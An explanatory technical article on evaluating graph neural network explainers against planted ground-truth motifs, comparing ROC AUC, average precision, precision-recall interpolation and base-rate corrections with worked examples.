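# Scoring feature-attribution and subgraph explanations: precision-recall and ROC measures

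## What an explainer produces and how it is marked right or wrong

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts may be words in a sentence, pixels in an image, or atoms and bonds in a molecule. When the input is a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges), the explanation is often a small part of that graph, called a subgraph explanation. A method that produces either kind of explanation is called an explainer. Engineers use explainers to find faults in a model and judge how far to trust it, and scientists use them to look for patterns in the data.

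Two explainers can give different explanations of the same prediction, so their developers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. If they know the correct explanation in advance, they can score each explainer's output against it. Several scores are in use, and the choice of score can change which explainer ranks highest.

Suppose a model classifies the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive. An explainer might give "superb" an importance score of 0.9, "acting" 0.4 and "the" close to zero. LIME and SHAP, two popular explainers for text, images and tables, pick out relevant features in this way. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) treats them as the counterparts of the subgraph methods used on graphs. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts which sport each person in a social network will take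 up. When the model predicts basketball for one person, the explanation is a handful of friendships that tie this person to a circle of friends who enjoy ball games.

Models that make predictions of this kind are usually graph neural networks, or GNNs. A GNN keeps a list of numbers for every node. In each layer, a node pools messages from its neighbours and combines the result with its own list. Each layer extends a node's reach by one hop, so a three-layer network classifies a node using only information from within three hops. The edges and node features in that neighbourhood fully determine the prediction, so the explainer built by Ying and colleagues needs to search only there. If the task is to classify a whole graph, such as a molecule, the model pools all the nodes, and every edge is a candidate for the explanation.

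### Soft masks and hard masks

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns one number for each edge in the neighbourhood. It maps this number to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the edge by that value before running the model. Gradient descent adjusts the values to preserve the model's original prediction, while a penalty on their sum pushes them down. Values for edges that the prediction doesn't need move towards zero. The result is a soft mask, which gives every edge a graded importance score.

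Turning a soft mask into a subgraph requires a cut-off. Ying and colleagues use the highest one that leaves at least a chosen number of edges, keeping any ties. They then discard everything outside the connected component that contains the node being explained.

PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), also scores edges, but it trains a single small neural network to do so instead of starting afresh for each prediction. The network computes each edge's score from the GNN's representations of the two nodes the edge connects. Once trained, it can score the edges behind predictions that were not in its training data. Anyone who wants a subgraph takes the top-ranked edges. Papers classify the method differently. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) calls its masks "approximated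 discrete", because the training procedure samples masks whose values lie close to 0 or 1. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) counts it among the soft-mask methods in its experiments. For scoring purposes, the soft-mask label fits better, since PGExplainer gives every edge a graded score.

A hard mask only marks each part of the input as included or excluded. Zorro, the explainer of Funke and colleagues, builds one step by step. It holds the selected parts of the input fixed, fills in the rest with random values, and checks how often the model still makes the same prediction. At each step it adds the node or node feature that raises this frequency most, and it stops when the frequency reaches a level the user has set, such as 85% or 98%. The output is a set of nodes and features; Zorro does not select edges.

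*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which also produces a hard mask but finds it with a tree search. The search starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes along each branch. SubgraphX scores each connected subgraph that remains by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the subgraph adds to the prediction when different sets of other nodes are present. The explanation is the highest-scoring connected subgraph within a size limit.

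Funke and colleagues argue that people struggle to interpret soft masks and prefer a plain selection, or hard mask. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explainers, gives some support to this view, since the soft masks in its node-classification tests were close to uniform and so showed little about what mattered. But a soft mask also ranks the edges, which shows which one to drop next if the explanation had to shrink. A hard mask has a single size and no ranking inside it, and this difference makes the two awkward to score side by side.

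### The planted-motif test

For most real data, nobody knows which edges a model should have relied on. Funke and colleagues compare looking for a record of these edges to asking the trained model what it was thinking. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial graphs and planting the correct edges in them.

Their best-known dataset is BA-Shapes. It starts from a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a random network in which a few nodes have many connections. They attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes of this graph. Each house has five nodes and six edges. Four edges form a square, and the other two join a roof node to the square's upper corners. They then added random edges across the whole graph as noise, one for every ten nodes. The GNN has to sort nodes into four classes: the top, middle and bottom of a house, and everything else. The nodes have no informative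 features, so the model can only use the pattern of connections.

Tree-Cycles is built the same way, but its base is a balanced binary tree of eight levels. Each of the 80 small planted patterns, called motifs, is a ring of six nodes, which again has six edges. The model only has to predict whether a node belongs to a ring.

When an explainer explains the model's classification of a node in a house motif, the reference explanation is that house's six edges, although the model may have used something else. Nodes in the base graph belong to no motif, so they are not tested.

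The Tree-Grid dataset replaces the rings with three-by-three grids. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs, gives the nodes features, and doubles the number of classes to eight. Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs, in which the model classifies whole graphs by whether they contain a house or a five-node ring. They also used MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They took the reference explanation for MUTAG from chemistry, counting the nitro group (NO2) and the amino group (NH2) as the motifs.

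Some datasets in this literature have no correct explanations to compare against. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu et al., 2023) lists graphs made from images of handwritten digits and from sentences labelled by sentiment. Researchers judge explanations of these graphs by eye, so none of the scores below apply to them.

### From explanation to edge classification

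Given a reference explanation, Luo and colleagues treated the explainer as a classifier of edges. Edges inside the motif are positives and all others are negatives. The explainer's importance scores serve as the classifier's predictions, so a good explainer scores motif edges higher than the rest. Their measure was AUC, the area under a curve that summarises this ranking.

Luo and colleagues said they were following the set-up of Ying and colleagues, who had already described explanation as a binary classification of edges, with importance scores as predictions. But the 2019 paper by Ying and colleagues reports "explanation accuracy" without giving a formula. Ordinary accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, needs a yes or no for every edge, and a soft mask gives only scores until someone applies a threshold. Himmelhuber and colleagues read the measure as ROC AUC, the area under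 the curve of recall against false positive rate. That reading fits the description and matches what Luo and colleagues did in 2020.

Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) still used this test in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, running it on six datasets with the same labels and the same AUC. They called the results "explanation faithfulness", a term that normally refers to how far an explanation reflects what the model itself used, but they measured agreement with the motif.

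"Accuracy" is used even more loosely, so accuracy figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. Himmelhuber and colleagues complain of its "wildly differing definitions". Funke and colleagues compute it over nodes, keeping the five highest-scoring nodes and reporting the share of all nodes that are correctly kept or left out. Kakkad and colleagues define it over edges, marking the top-scoring edges positive and the rest negative. Lucic and colleagues, whose explainer looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, report at least 94% accuracy. Himmelhuber and colleagues take this to mean the proportion of explanations that are correct.

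### The four counts and what follows from them

Once an explanation is a definite set of edges, every edge in the neighbourhood falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. For example, a node in a house might have a neighbourhood of 100 edges, six of them in the house, and the explainer might return eight edges, four of them in the house.

| | Edge is in the reference explanation | Edge is outside it |
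|---|---|---|
| Explainer selects the edge | True positive (TP): 4 | False positive (FP): 4 |
| Explainer leaves it out | False negative (FN): 2 | True negative (TN): 90 |

Four quantities come straight from the table:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the selected edges that belong to the reference explanation. Here it is 4/8, or 50%.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference explanation that the explainer selected. Here it is 4/6, or 67%. Another name for it is the true positive rate.
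- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of the edges outside the reference explanation that the explainer selected. Here it is 4/94, or about 4%.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all edges that belong to the reference explanation. Here it is 6/100, or 6%.

The base rate depends only on the graph and the motif, so it is the same for every explainer. It is also the precision an explainer would reach on average by picking edges at random. The denominators of recall and false positive rate are also fixed before any explainer runs, at six and 94 in this case, but the denominator of precision is the number of edges the explainer returns.

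The same table shows why plain accuracy is a poor guide. Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by all edges, or 94/100 here. An explainer that returned nothing would also score 94%, because it would be right about the 94 edges outside the house. Funke and colleagues give the same warning about their own test, where five house nodes sit among about 100 others, so they report precision alongside accuracy.

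### Why the base rate is usually low

An explanation is supposed to be small, but the neighbourhood the explainer draws it from grows quickly with each layer of the network. In a graph where some nodes have many connections, a three-hop neighbourhood can contain very many edges, while the house motif has only six.

Papers often omit the base rate, but readers can sometimes estimate it from the published results. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) cut GNNExplainer's output on BA-Shapes to six edges, the number in a house, and reported precision and recall of 60.08% and accuracy of 95.25%. On average, about 3.6 of the six selected edges were right, which leaves 2.4 wrong selections and 2.4 missed house edges, or 4.8 errors. If those errors make up 4.75% of the edges, the neighbourhood has about 100 edges and the base rate is about 6%. The figures for Gem, another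 explainer in the same comparison, give an estimate of about 140 edges and a base rate nearer 4%. On Tree-Cycles, the same calculation gives around 50 edges and a base rate of 11% or 12%.

These numbers are rough because the calculation uses averages over many nodes as if they described one typical node, and assumes that the accuracy counts only edges. Lucic and colleagues describe neighbourhoods in BA-Shapes as at least an order of magnitude larger than those in the tree datasets, which suggests a much wider gap between the two datasets. If a BA-Shapes neighbourhood had 1,000 edges, the house would make up 0.6% of them. The name of a dataset is therefore not enough to determine its base rate, and anyone who quotes a base rate should also give the edge count used to calculate it.

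The base rate also depends on the choice of reference explanation. A MUTAG molecule has about 31 bonds on average, so if the reference is a single nitro group, which has two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the base rate is around 6%. But *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* took the motif to be a nitro group together with the benzene ring that carries it. That motif has nine bonds (two in the nitro group, six in the ring and one joining them), which raises the base rate above 25%. The base rate can be high for text too. If "superb" and "acting" are the right answer for the eight-word film review, it is 25%.

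## How ROC and precision-recall curves are built from one ranking of edges

A confusion matrix describes an explanation with a fixed set of edges, such as the eight in the example above. A soft mask has a different confusion matrix at each cut-off, because lowering the cut-off adds edges. To score the whole mask, researchers try every cut-off and plot the results, usually as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve or a precision-recall curve.

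Suppose two explainers score the same neighbourhood of 100 edges, six of which form a house motif, and neither gives two edges the same score. Sorting the edges from highest score to lowest turns each soft mask into a ranking. Explainer A ranks the motif edges 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20. Explainer B ranks five of them 1 to 5 and the sixth 55. The table shows the counts at each cut-off that adds a motif edge, except B's ranks 2 to 4, where precision is 1, as it is at ranks 1 and 5.

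| Explainer | Edges selected | True positives | False positives | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.043 | 0.200 |
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.064 | 0.250 |
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.074 | 0.300 |
| A | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.667 | 0.085 | 0.333 |
| A | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.833 | 0.106 | 0.333 |
| A | 20 | 6 | 14 | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.300 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
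| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 55 | 6 | 49 | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.109 |

Explainer A ranks all six edges of the house in its top 20, mixed with 14 wrong ones. Explainer B ranks five of the house's edges first but places the sixth much lower.

### The ROC curve and its area

The ROC curve has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the explanation is empty, and follows the ranking one edge at a time. Each motif edge moves the curve up by 1/6, and each non-motif edge moves it right by 1/94. The curve reaches the top right corner after all 100 edges.

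A's curve moves four steps right before its first step up, then climbs quickly and reaches full recall at a false positive rate of 0.149. B's curve goes straight up to a recall of 5/6, then moves 49 steps right before its last step up.

Each motif edge contributes a horizontal strip of height 1/6 to the area under this curve, the ROC AUC. The strip would span the full width of the plot if no wrong edge stood above that motif edge in the ranking, and every wrong edge above it shortens the strip by 1/94. The area therefore depends on how many wrong edges stand above each motif edge:

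- Explainer A: 4 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 10 + 14 = 49
- Explainer B: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 49 = 49

Both curves lose 49/(6 × 94), or 49/564, of the plot. That leaves 515/564, so both explainers have a ROC AUC of 0.913.

564 is also the number of ways to pair a motif edge with an edge outside the motif. The motif edge ranks higher in 515 of these pairs and lower in the other 49. ROC AUC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge outranks a randomly chosen edge outside the motif.

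If the scores are unrelated to the motif, a motif edge is equally likely to rank above or below any other edge, so ROC AUC is 0.5 on average. Chance performance lies on the diagonal of the plot. For example, an explainer that selects each edge with probability 0.3 will select about 30% of the motif edges and about 30% of the others. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, call this a universal baseline because it stays the same whatever the share of positives. An AUC near 0 means that the explainer ranks the motif edges last.

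When a motif edge and a wrong edge have the same score, the standard rule counts the pair as half right. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) include this rule in their definition of ROC AUC in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. Suppose Explainer B had given a score of zero to every edge after its first five. The sixth motif edge would then tie with all 94 wrong edges. The first five motif edges would still rank above every wrong edge, giving 470 correctly ordered pairs. The 94 ties would count as 47 more, so ROC AUC would be 517/564, or 0.917.

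Some evaluation code skips the rule and processes tied edges in whatever order the data file lists them. In this example, ROC AUC could then be anywhere from 0.833 to 1, depending on where the file lists the sixth motif edge. Synthetic graphs are particularly prone to this error because a program that builds the base graph first and attaches the motifs afterwards may list every motif edge last.

Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, show that in general, if a share τ of all pairs is tied, the order within ties can shift ROC AUC by up to τ/2 in either direction. They found code of this kind in the evaluation of UCF-Crime, a benchmark for spotting unusual events in surveillance video. They tested models that answer questions about video segments, such as whether a segment shows an anomaly. When they used only the model's final answer as the score, ROC AUC differed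 by 31 percentage points on average between the best and worst tie orders. When they used the probabilities behind the answer, which rarely tie, the difference was 0.23 points.

### The precision-recall curve and average precision

The precision-recall curve uses the same cut-offs as the ROC curve but plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis. Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that, for a given dataset, the two curves contain the same confusion matrices, and therefore the same information, except where recall is zero.

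The precision-recall curve has a quite different shape from the ROC curve: it is a sawtooth. Each motif edge moves the curve to the right and raises precision, unless it is already 1. Any other edge leaves recall unchanged and lowers precision, unless it is already 0. A's precision is 0 for the first four cut-offs, rises to 0.2 at rank 5, falls to 0.14 by rank 7 and rises to 0.25 at rank 8. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) points out that a precision-recall curve need not fall steadily from left to right, though people often picture it that way. A's precision does not reach its highest value until rank 12, and it reaches that value again at rank 15.

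The precision-recall curve always ends on the right at recall 1 and precision equal to the base rate, here 0.06, because every edge has been selected by then. At the left-hand end, the explanation is empty, so its precision is 0/0. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) calls this starting point indeterminate. Many programs set precision to 1 there, which can change the area under the curve considerably.

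Average precision needs no starting point. At each cut-off it takes the increase in recall since the previous cut-off, multiplies it by the precision at the current one, and adds up the products:

AP = sum of (current recall − previous recall) × current precision

Recall only increases when a motif edge comes in, and then by 1/6. When no scores are tied, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at the six motif edges:

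- Explainer A: (1/5 + 2/8 + 3/10 + 4/12 + 5/15 + 6/20) / 6 = 1.717 / 6 = 0.286
- Explainer B: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/4 + 5/5 + 6/55) / 6 = 5.109 / 6 = 0.852

The explainers tied on ROC AUC, but by average precision B is far ahead.

A theorem in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the gap. Both measures can be written as 1 minus an average loss over the motif edges. For ROC AUC, the loss for each motif edge is the number of wrong edges ranked above it divided by 94, the total number of wrong edges. For average precision, the same number is divided by the motif edge's rank. A's first motif edge has four wrong edges above it, so its loss is 4/94, or 0.04, for ROC AUC and 4/5, or 0.80, for average precision. B's last motif edge has 49 above it, so its losses are 0.52 and 0.89. Under average precision, B's stray edge is only slightly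 worse than A's near miss, and B has one stray edge while A has six near misses.

McDermott and colleagues also looked at the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a motif edge with a wrong edge directly above it. Each swap corrects the order of one pair, so it adds the same amount to ROC AUC, here 1/564, or 0.0018. The gain in average precision depends on the position of the swap. Moving A's first motif edge from rank 5 to rank 4 adds 0.0083, moving its last from 20 to 19 adds 0.0026, and moving B's stray edge from 55 to 54 adds 0.0003. Average precision therefore gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The next section discusses whether this makes it the better choice when motif edges are rare.

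Davis and Goadrich proved that if one curve is at least as high as another everywhere in the ROC plot, the same is true in the precision-recall plot. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore clearly rank two explainers in opposite orders only if the explainers' curves cross. The ROC curves of A and B do cross, since B has higher recall at low false positive rates and A has higher recall at rates between 0.149 and 0.521. Davis and Goadrich built a more extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has a lower ROC AUC than the other (0.813 against 0.875) but a much larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.514 against 0.038).

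### Chance and the base rate

On average, the precision of random picks equals the base rate, so the chance line in a precision-recall plot is flat. For this neighbourhood it lies at 0.06. An explainer that gives every edge the same score has only one cut-off, at which it selects every edge, so its average precision is exactly 0.06. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) states the general rule that constant scores give an average precision equal to the base rate.

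Shuffling the edges at random gives an expected average precision, or chance level, a little above the base rate. A motif edge sometimes lands in first place by luck, and its precision of 1 raises the average more than an unlucky ranking can lower it. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with one positive and one negative. The two possible orders have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, so the chance level is 0.75, although the base rate is 0.5. With 100 positives among 10,000 items the difference almost disappears, and they put the chance level at 0.011 against a base rate of 0.010. For a neighbourhood with six motif edges among 100, the chance level is about 0.10, so an explainer with an average precision of 0.09 scores above the base rate of 0.06 but below the chance level.

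Chance-level average precision rises with the base rate, so the same score can be good on one graph and poor on another. On MUTAG, the base rate is about 6% if the reference explanation is the nitro group alone, so an average precision of 0.25 is well above chance. Including the benzene ring in the reference raises the base rate to more than 25%, which makes the same score no better than guessing.

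Average precision also changes with the base rate when the explainer's behaviour doesn't. Suppose each of the 94 wrong edges in the example became ten edges at the same place in the ranking. The neighbourhood would have 946 edges and a base rate of 0.6%, as in the larger of the two BA-Shapes estimates above. Every false positive rate would stay the same, and so would both ROC AUCs. The average precisions would not:

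| | ROC AUC | Average precision, 100 edges | Average precision, 946 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.913 | 0.286 | 0.039 |
| Explainer B | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.835 |

A's score falls sharply because wrong edges rank above all its motif edges, and there are now ten times as many of them. B's score hardly changes because no wrong edges rank above its first five motif edges. No single factor can therefore convert average precision from one base rate to another. Dividing by the base rate doesn't remove the dependence either, since the ratio rises from 4.8 to 6.2 for A and from 14 to 132 for B.

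Baygin and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on simulated scores. They kept 100 positives and repeated each of 100 negatives 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. ROC AUC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A second guide, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), reports an average precision of 0.918 in a group with 50% positives and 0.463 in one with 5%, and recommends printing the base rate beside every average precision. For explainers, that advice matters most when a table compares several datasets. Within one neighbourhood, the base rate is the same for every explainer, so their average precisions can be compared fairly.

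### Why a straight line between points is wrong

Points on an ROC plot can be joined by straight lines because the performance along each line is achievable. Choosing between two cut-offs with a weighted coin toss gives true and false positive rates that, on average, lie exactly on the line between their two points.

The same coin toss produces a curve in the precision-recall plot because the denominator of precision, the number of selected edges, changes along the way. Davis and Goadrich use an example dataset with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One cut-off gives five true and five false positives, for a precision of 0.5. A lower one gives ten true and 30 false positives, for a precision of 0.25. Moving from the first to the second adds five false positives for each extra true positive. The table compares the resulting precision with a straight line between the two points.

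| True positives | False positives | Recall | Actual precision | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A straight line between two points on a precision-recall curve is too high everywhere between them, and the error grows as the points get farther apart. In Davis and Goadrich's most extreme example, the data have 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, and the curve has one measured point, at recall 0.02 and precision 1. A straight line from that point to the far end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031.

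The trapezoidal rule connects neighboring points on the curve with straight lines and adds up the area under them. Average precision uses steps instead, multiplying each increase in recall by the precision at the end of that increase and adding the results. The Python library scikit-learn computes the step-wise version in its *average_precision_score* function, and its documentation warns that the trapezoidal rule "can be too optimistic".

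With few motif edges, the error may be positive or negative. The next table gives the results for the two example explainers. Both trapezoidal versions start from a precision of 1 at zero recall.

| Calculation | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (steps) | 0.286 | 0.852 |
| Trapezoids through all 100 cut-offs | 0.242 | 0.850 |
| Trapezoids through the six motif-edge points only | 0.344 | 0.926 |

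If the trapezoidal area is calculated from every cut-off, it falls below average precision, because each trapezoid begins at the low point of the sawtooth, just before a motif edge is added. Using only the points at the motif edges skips those low points and makes the area too large. Average precision and the trapezoidal area over every cut-off are nearly equal when there are hundreds of motif edges and no ties, but with six motif edges the difference is large enough to matter when two explainers have close scores.

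Ties distort the area under the precision-recall curve more. When Explainer B gives zero to every edge after its first five, its curve jumps from a recall of 5/6 and a precision of 1 to full recall and a precision of 0.06. Average precision drops from 0.852 to 0.843, but the trapezoidal area through all cut-offs rises from 0.850 to 0.922, although the explainer provides less information. A continuous version of the rule of Davis and Goadrich gives 0.861. Their original version adds points only at whole numbers of true positives, so it would add none between five and six.

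Baygin and colleagues measured the same effect with scikit-learn 1.9.1. On scores with many distinct values, average precision was 0.354 and the trapezoidal area was 0.353. After they rounded the scores to seven distinct values, average precision fell to 0.230 and the trapezoidal area rose to 0.412.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison. Song and Lee compared two ways of scoring one model's answers on XD-Violence, a benchmark of violent scenes in video. The score that used only the final yes or no never reached a precision above 52% at any cut-off, yet its trapezoidal area was 74%, compared with an average precision of 51%. The score based on the answer probabilities was about 70% by both calculations. The trapezoidal rule therefore ranks the cruder yes-or-no score higher, while average precision correctly ranks it lower. Song and Lee repeated the comparison with seven answer formats,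 averaging over four models. The trapezoidal rule reversed the result for six of the seven formats on XD-Violence and four of the seven on UCF-Crime.

### Software packages that disagree

Researchers rarely write their own code to compute these areas. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested ten packages that compute both areas and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. Most of the packages gave matching values for ROC AUC, but their values for the precision-recall area differed.

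In the first test, a classifier labeled each cell in blood samples yes or no for one type of immune cell, so almost all the cells had tied scores. For the same predictions, the ten packages returned six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values and straight-line interpolation the highest.

Chen and colleagues traced the differences to a few decisions. Some packages join tied groups with straight lines, and some always start the curve at a precision of 1, even when the first real point is much lower. One orders tied items by their position in the input file. Others leave points off the curve or stop before it covers the full range of recall. Several packages offer more than one method, so naming the package is not enough to identify the calculation.

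The rankings also changed. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last, depending on the package and its settings. In another, on finding which genes certain proteins regulate, one of the 29 classifiers ranked second with one package and 25th with another. The package versions date from August 2023, and their developers may have fixed some of the faults since.

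These data were biological, but the same conditions arise when scoring explainers. Motifs are small, so each point on the curve has a large effect on the area, and soft masks that push scores towards 0 or 1 can produce ties once a program rounds them. If a paper reports "PR AUC" or "AUPRC" without saying how it joined the points, its value may not be comparable with another paper's average precision. Chen and colleagues advise authors to avoid straight-line interpolation, to name the package, version and method, and to report results from more than one method where possible.

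### Attempts to correct for the base rate

Careful calculation removes the disagreements between packages but leaves the dependence on the base rate. Two proposals try to reduce it.

The first starts from the fact that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible. An explainer that has found three of the six motif edges can have selected at most 94 wrong ones, so its precision cannot be below 3/97. In *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012), the general limit is

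precision ≥ πr / (1 − π + πr)

where π is the base rate and r is recall. Everything below this limit is out of reach, and even the worst possible ranking receives the area underneath it. That free area is

minimum area = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

The minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.03 at a base rate of 6%, 0.14 at 25% and 0.31 at 50%. Average precision has a different minimum, which depends on the number of motif edges as well as the base rate. For six motif edges and 94 others, it is 0.036.

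Boyd and colleagues show why this matters with a film database, where a model predicts different kinds of facts. About half of the candidate facts about gender are true, compared with about 5% of those about genre. An area of 0.4 under the precision-recall curve is therefore worse than guessing for gender but fairly good for genre, yet a plain average over the two treats both scores as equal.

Their remedy is to subtract the minimum and divide by the remaining range, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best always scores 1. The same rescaling lowers A's average precision from 0.286 to 0.260 and B's from 0.852 to 0.846. It therefore makes little difference at low base rates, but it matters more for motifs that make up a quarter or half of the input.

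Rescaling the range does not make scores between its endpoints comparable across different ratios of negatives to positives. Boyd and colleagues found this when they tested a model trained to predict who advises whom in a university department. Its rescaled area was 0.785 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but 0.316 on the original data, which had 24 negatives for every positive. In the worked example, A's rescaled average precision likewise falls from 0.260 to 0.035 when the neighbourhood grows to 946 edges.

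Flach and Kull make a more thorough change and replace both axes. Their starting point is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The baseline to beat is an explainer that selects every edge, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate. Any selection whose precision or recall is below the base rate has a lower F1 score than this baseline, so they discard that part of the plot and stretch the rest:

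- Precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)
- Recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

Each gain is 0 when the corresponding precision or recall equals the base rate, and 1 when it is perfect. At rank 8, A has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.33, which become a precision gain of 0.81 and a recall gain of 0.87. Plotting precision gain against recall gain produces the precision-recall-gain curve. Straight lines between its points are valid, and the area under it is directly related to the expected value of a rescaled F1 score, unlike the area under the ordinary precision-recall curve.

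The choice between these areas affects which method ranks first. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. The top model under the ordinary precision-recall area differed from the top model under the gain version in 24% of the tasks. The top model under ROC AUC differed from the one under the ordinary version in 29% of the tasks and from the one under the gain version in 22%.

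A drawback of the new axes is that, for small motifs, the first motif edge found takes up most of the plot's width. Precision gain does not depend on the base rate, because the formula simplifies to 1 minus the false positive rate divided by recall. A's precision gains are therefore the same with 946 edges as with 100. Recall gain does depend on the base rate. With six motif edges among 100, finding the first one brings recall gain to 0.68, so that edge takes up more than two thirds of the horizontal axis, while the sixth takes up about 1%. With 946 edges, the first one takes up 97%. The area then depends almost entirely on how early the first motif edge appears, and very little on whether the explainer found the rest of the house.

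Sutariya and Petersen (2025) describe another problem in *meval*, a software toolbox for checking medical-imaging models. The area begins at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the base rate. If the highest-scoring item is a positive, the first measurable recall may already be above the base rate, and then the area has no defined starting value. This happens with explainer B, whose first edge brings recall to 1/6, well above the base rate of 0.06. A's area is defined only because its first edge is wrong. With a six-edge motif and untied scores, every explainer that ranks a motif edge first has an undefined area whenever the base rate is below 1/6.

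Sutariya and Petersen also report that the original code for these curves has known faults and has not been maintained for years. Their replacement lets users start the area at a higher recall. Starting at a recall of 1/6, where both explainers have a measured point, gives an average precision gain of 0.76 for A and 0.98 for B.

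## Does a rare positive class make ROC AUC misleading?

The edges of a house motif may make up 6% of a neighbourhood or less. Many papers hold that ROC AUC gives too favourable a picture when positives are this rare, and Himmelhuber and colleagues applied the charge to explainers in 2021. Their argument has four steps:

1. ROC AUC only measures how well an explainer ranks the edges, whereas users care how likely the explanation is to be correct.
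2. Most edges lie outside both the motif and the explanation. These true negatives pull the false positive rate down.
3. ROC AUC therefore comes out too optimistic.
4. Researchers should use the area under the precision-recall curve instead, and add recall at a fixed cut-off.

To show the effect, they trained a plain three-layer GNN on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles and explained its predictions with GNNExplainer. They scored each soft mask against the planted motif both ways and averaged the results by node type. They call the middle nodes of a house "shoulder" nodes.

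| Node explained | ROC AUC (standard deviation) | PR AUC (standard deviation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.19) | 0.29 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.98 (0.91, as printed) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.47 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.56 (0.22) | 0.37 |
| Cycle | 0.71 (0.22) | 0.55 (0.16) | 0.16 |

The standard deviation of 0.91 must be an error, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.14.

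Himmelhuber and colleagues took the gaps as confirmation that ROC AUC overstates the quality of the explanations and that PR AUC evaluates them more completely. The gaps are real, but whether they support this conclusion depends on the reasoning that links the two.

### The warning about ROC plots

The point about imbalance comes from bioinformatics. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers on balanced datasets with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and on imbalanced datasets with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

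One of their classifiers has a cut-off with a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.16. On the balanced dataset, this cut-off gives 500 true positives and 160 false ones, so about three in four selections are right. On the imbalanced dataset, it gives 500 true positives and 1,600 false ones, so only about one in four is right. Both ROC plots show the cut-off at the same point, and its low false positive rate may lead someone to conclude that the classifier's selections are reliable even on the imbalanced dataset, where most of them are wrong.

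The warning about rare positives is mainly about how people read the ROC plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier attribute the problem to an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The false positive rate itself is correct, and every simulated classifier had the same ROC AUC in both datasets. They also criticise ROC AUC, chiefly because it can hide differences at the top of a ranking. Himmelhuber and colleagues broadened the warning, claiming that ROC AUC itself is misleading whenever classes are highly imbalanced.

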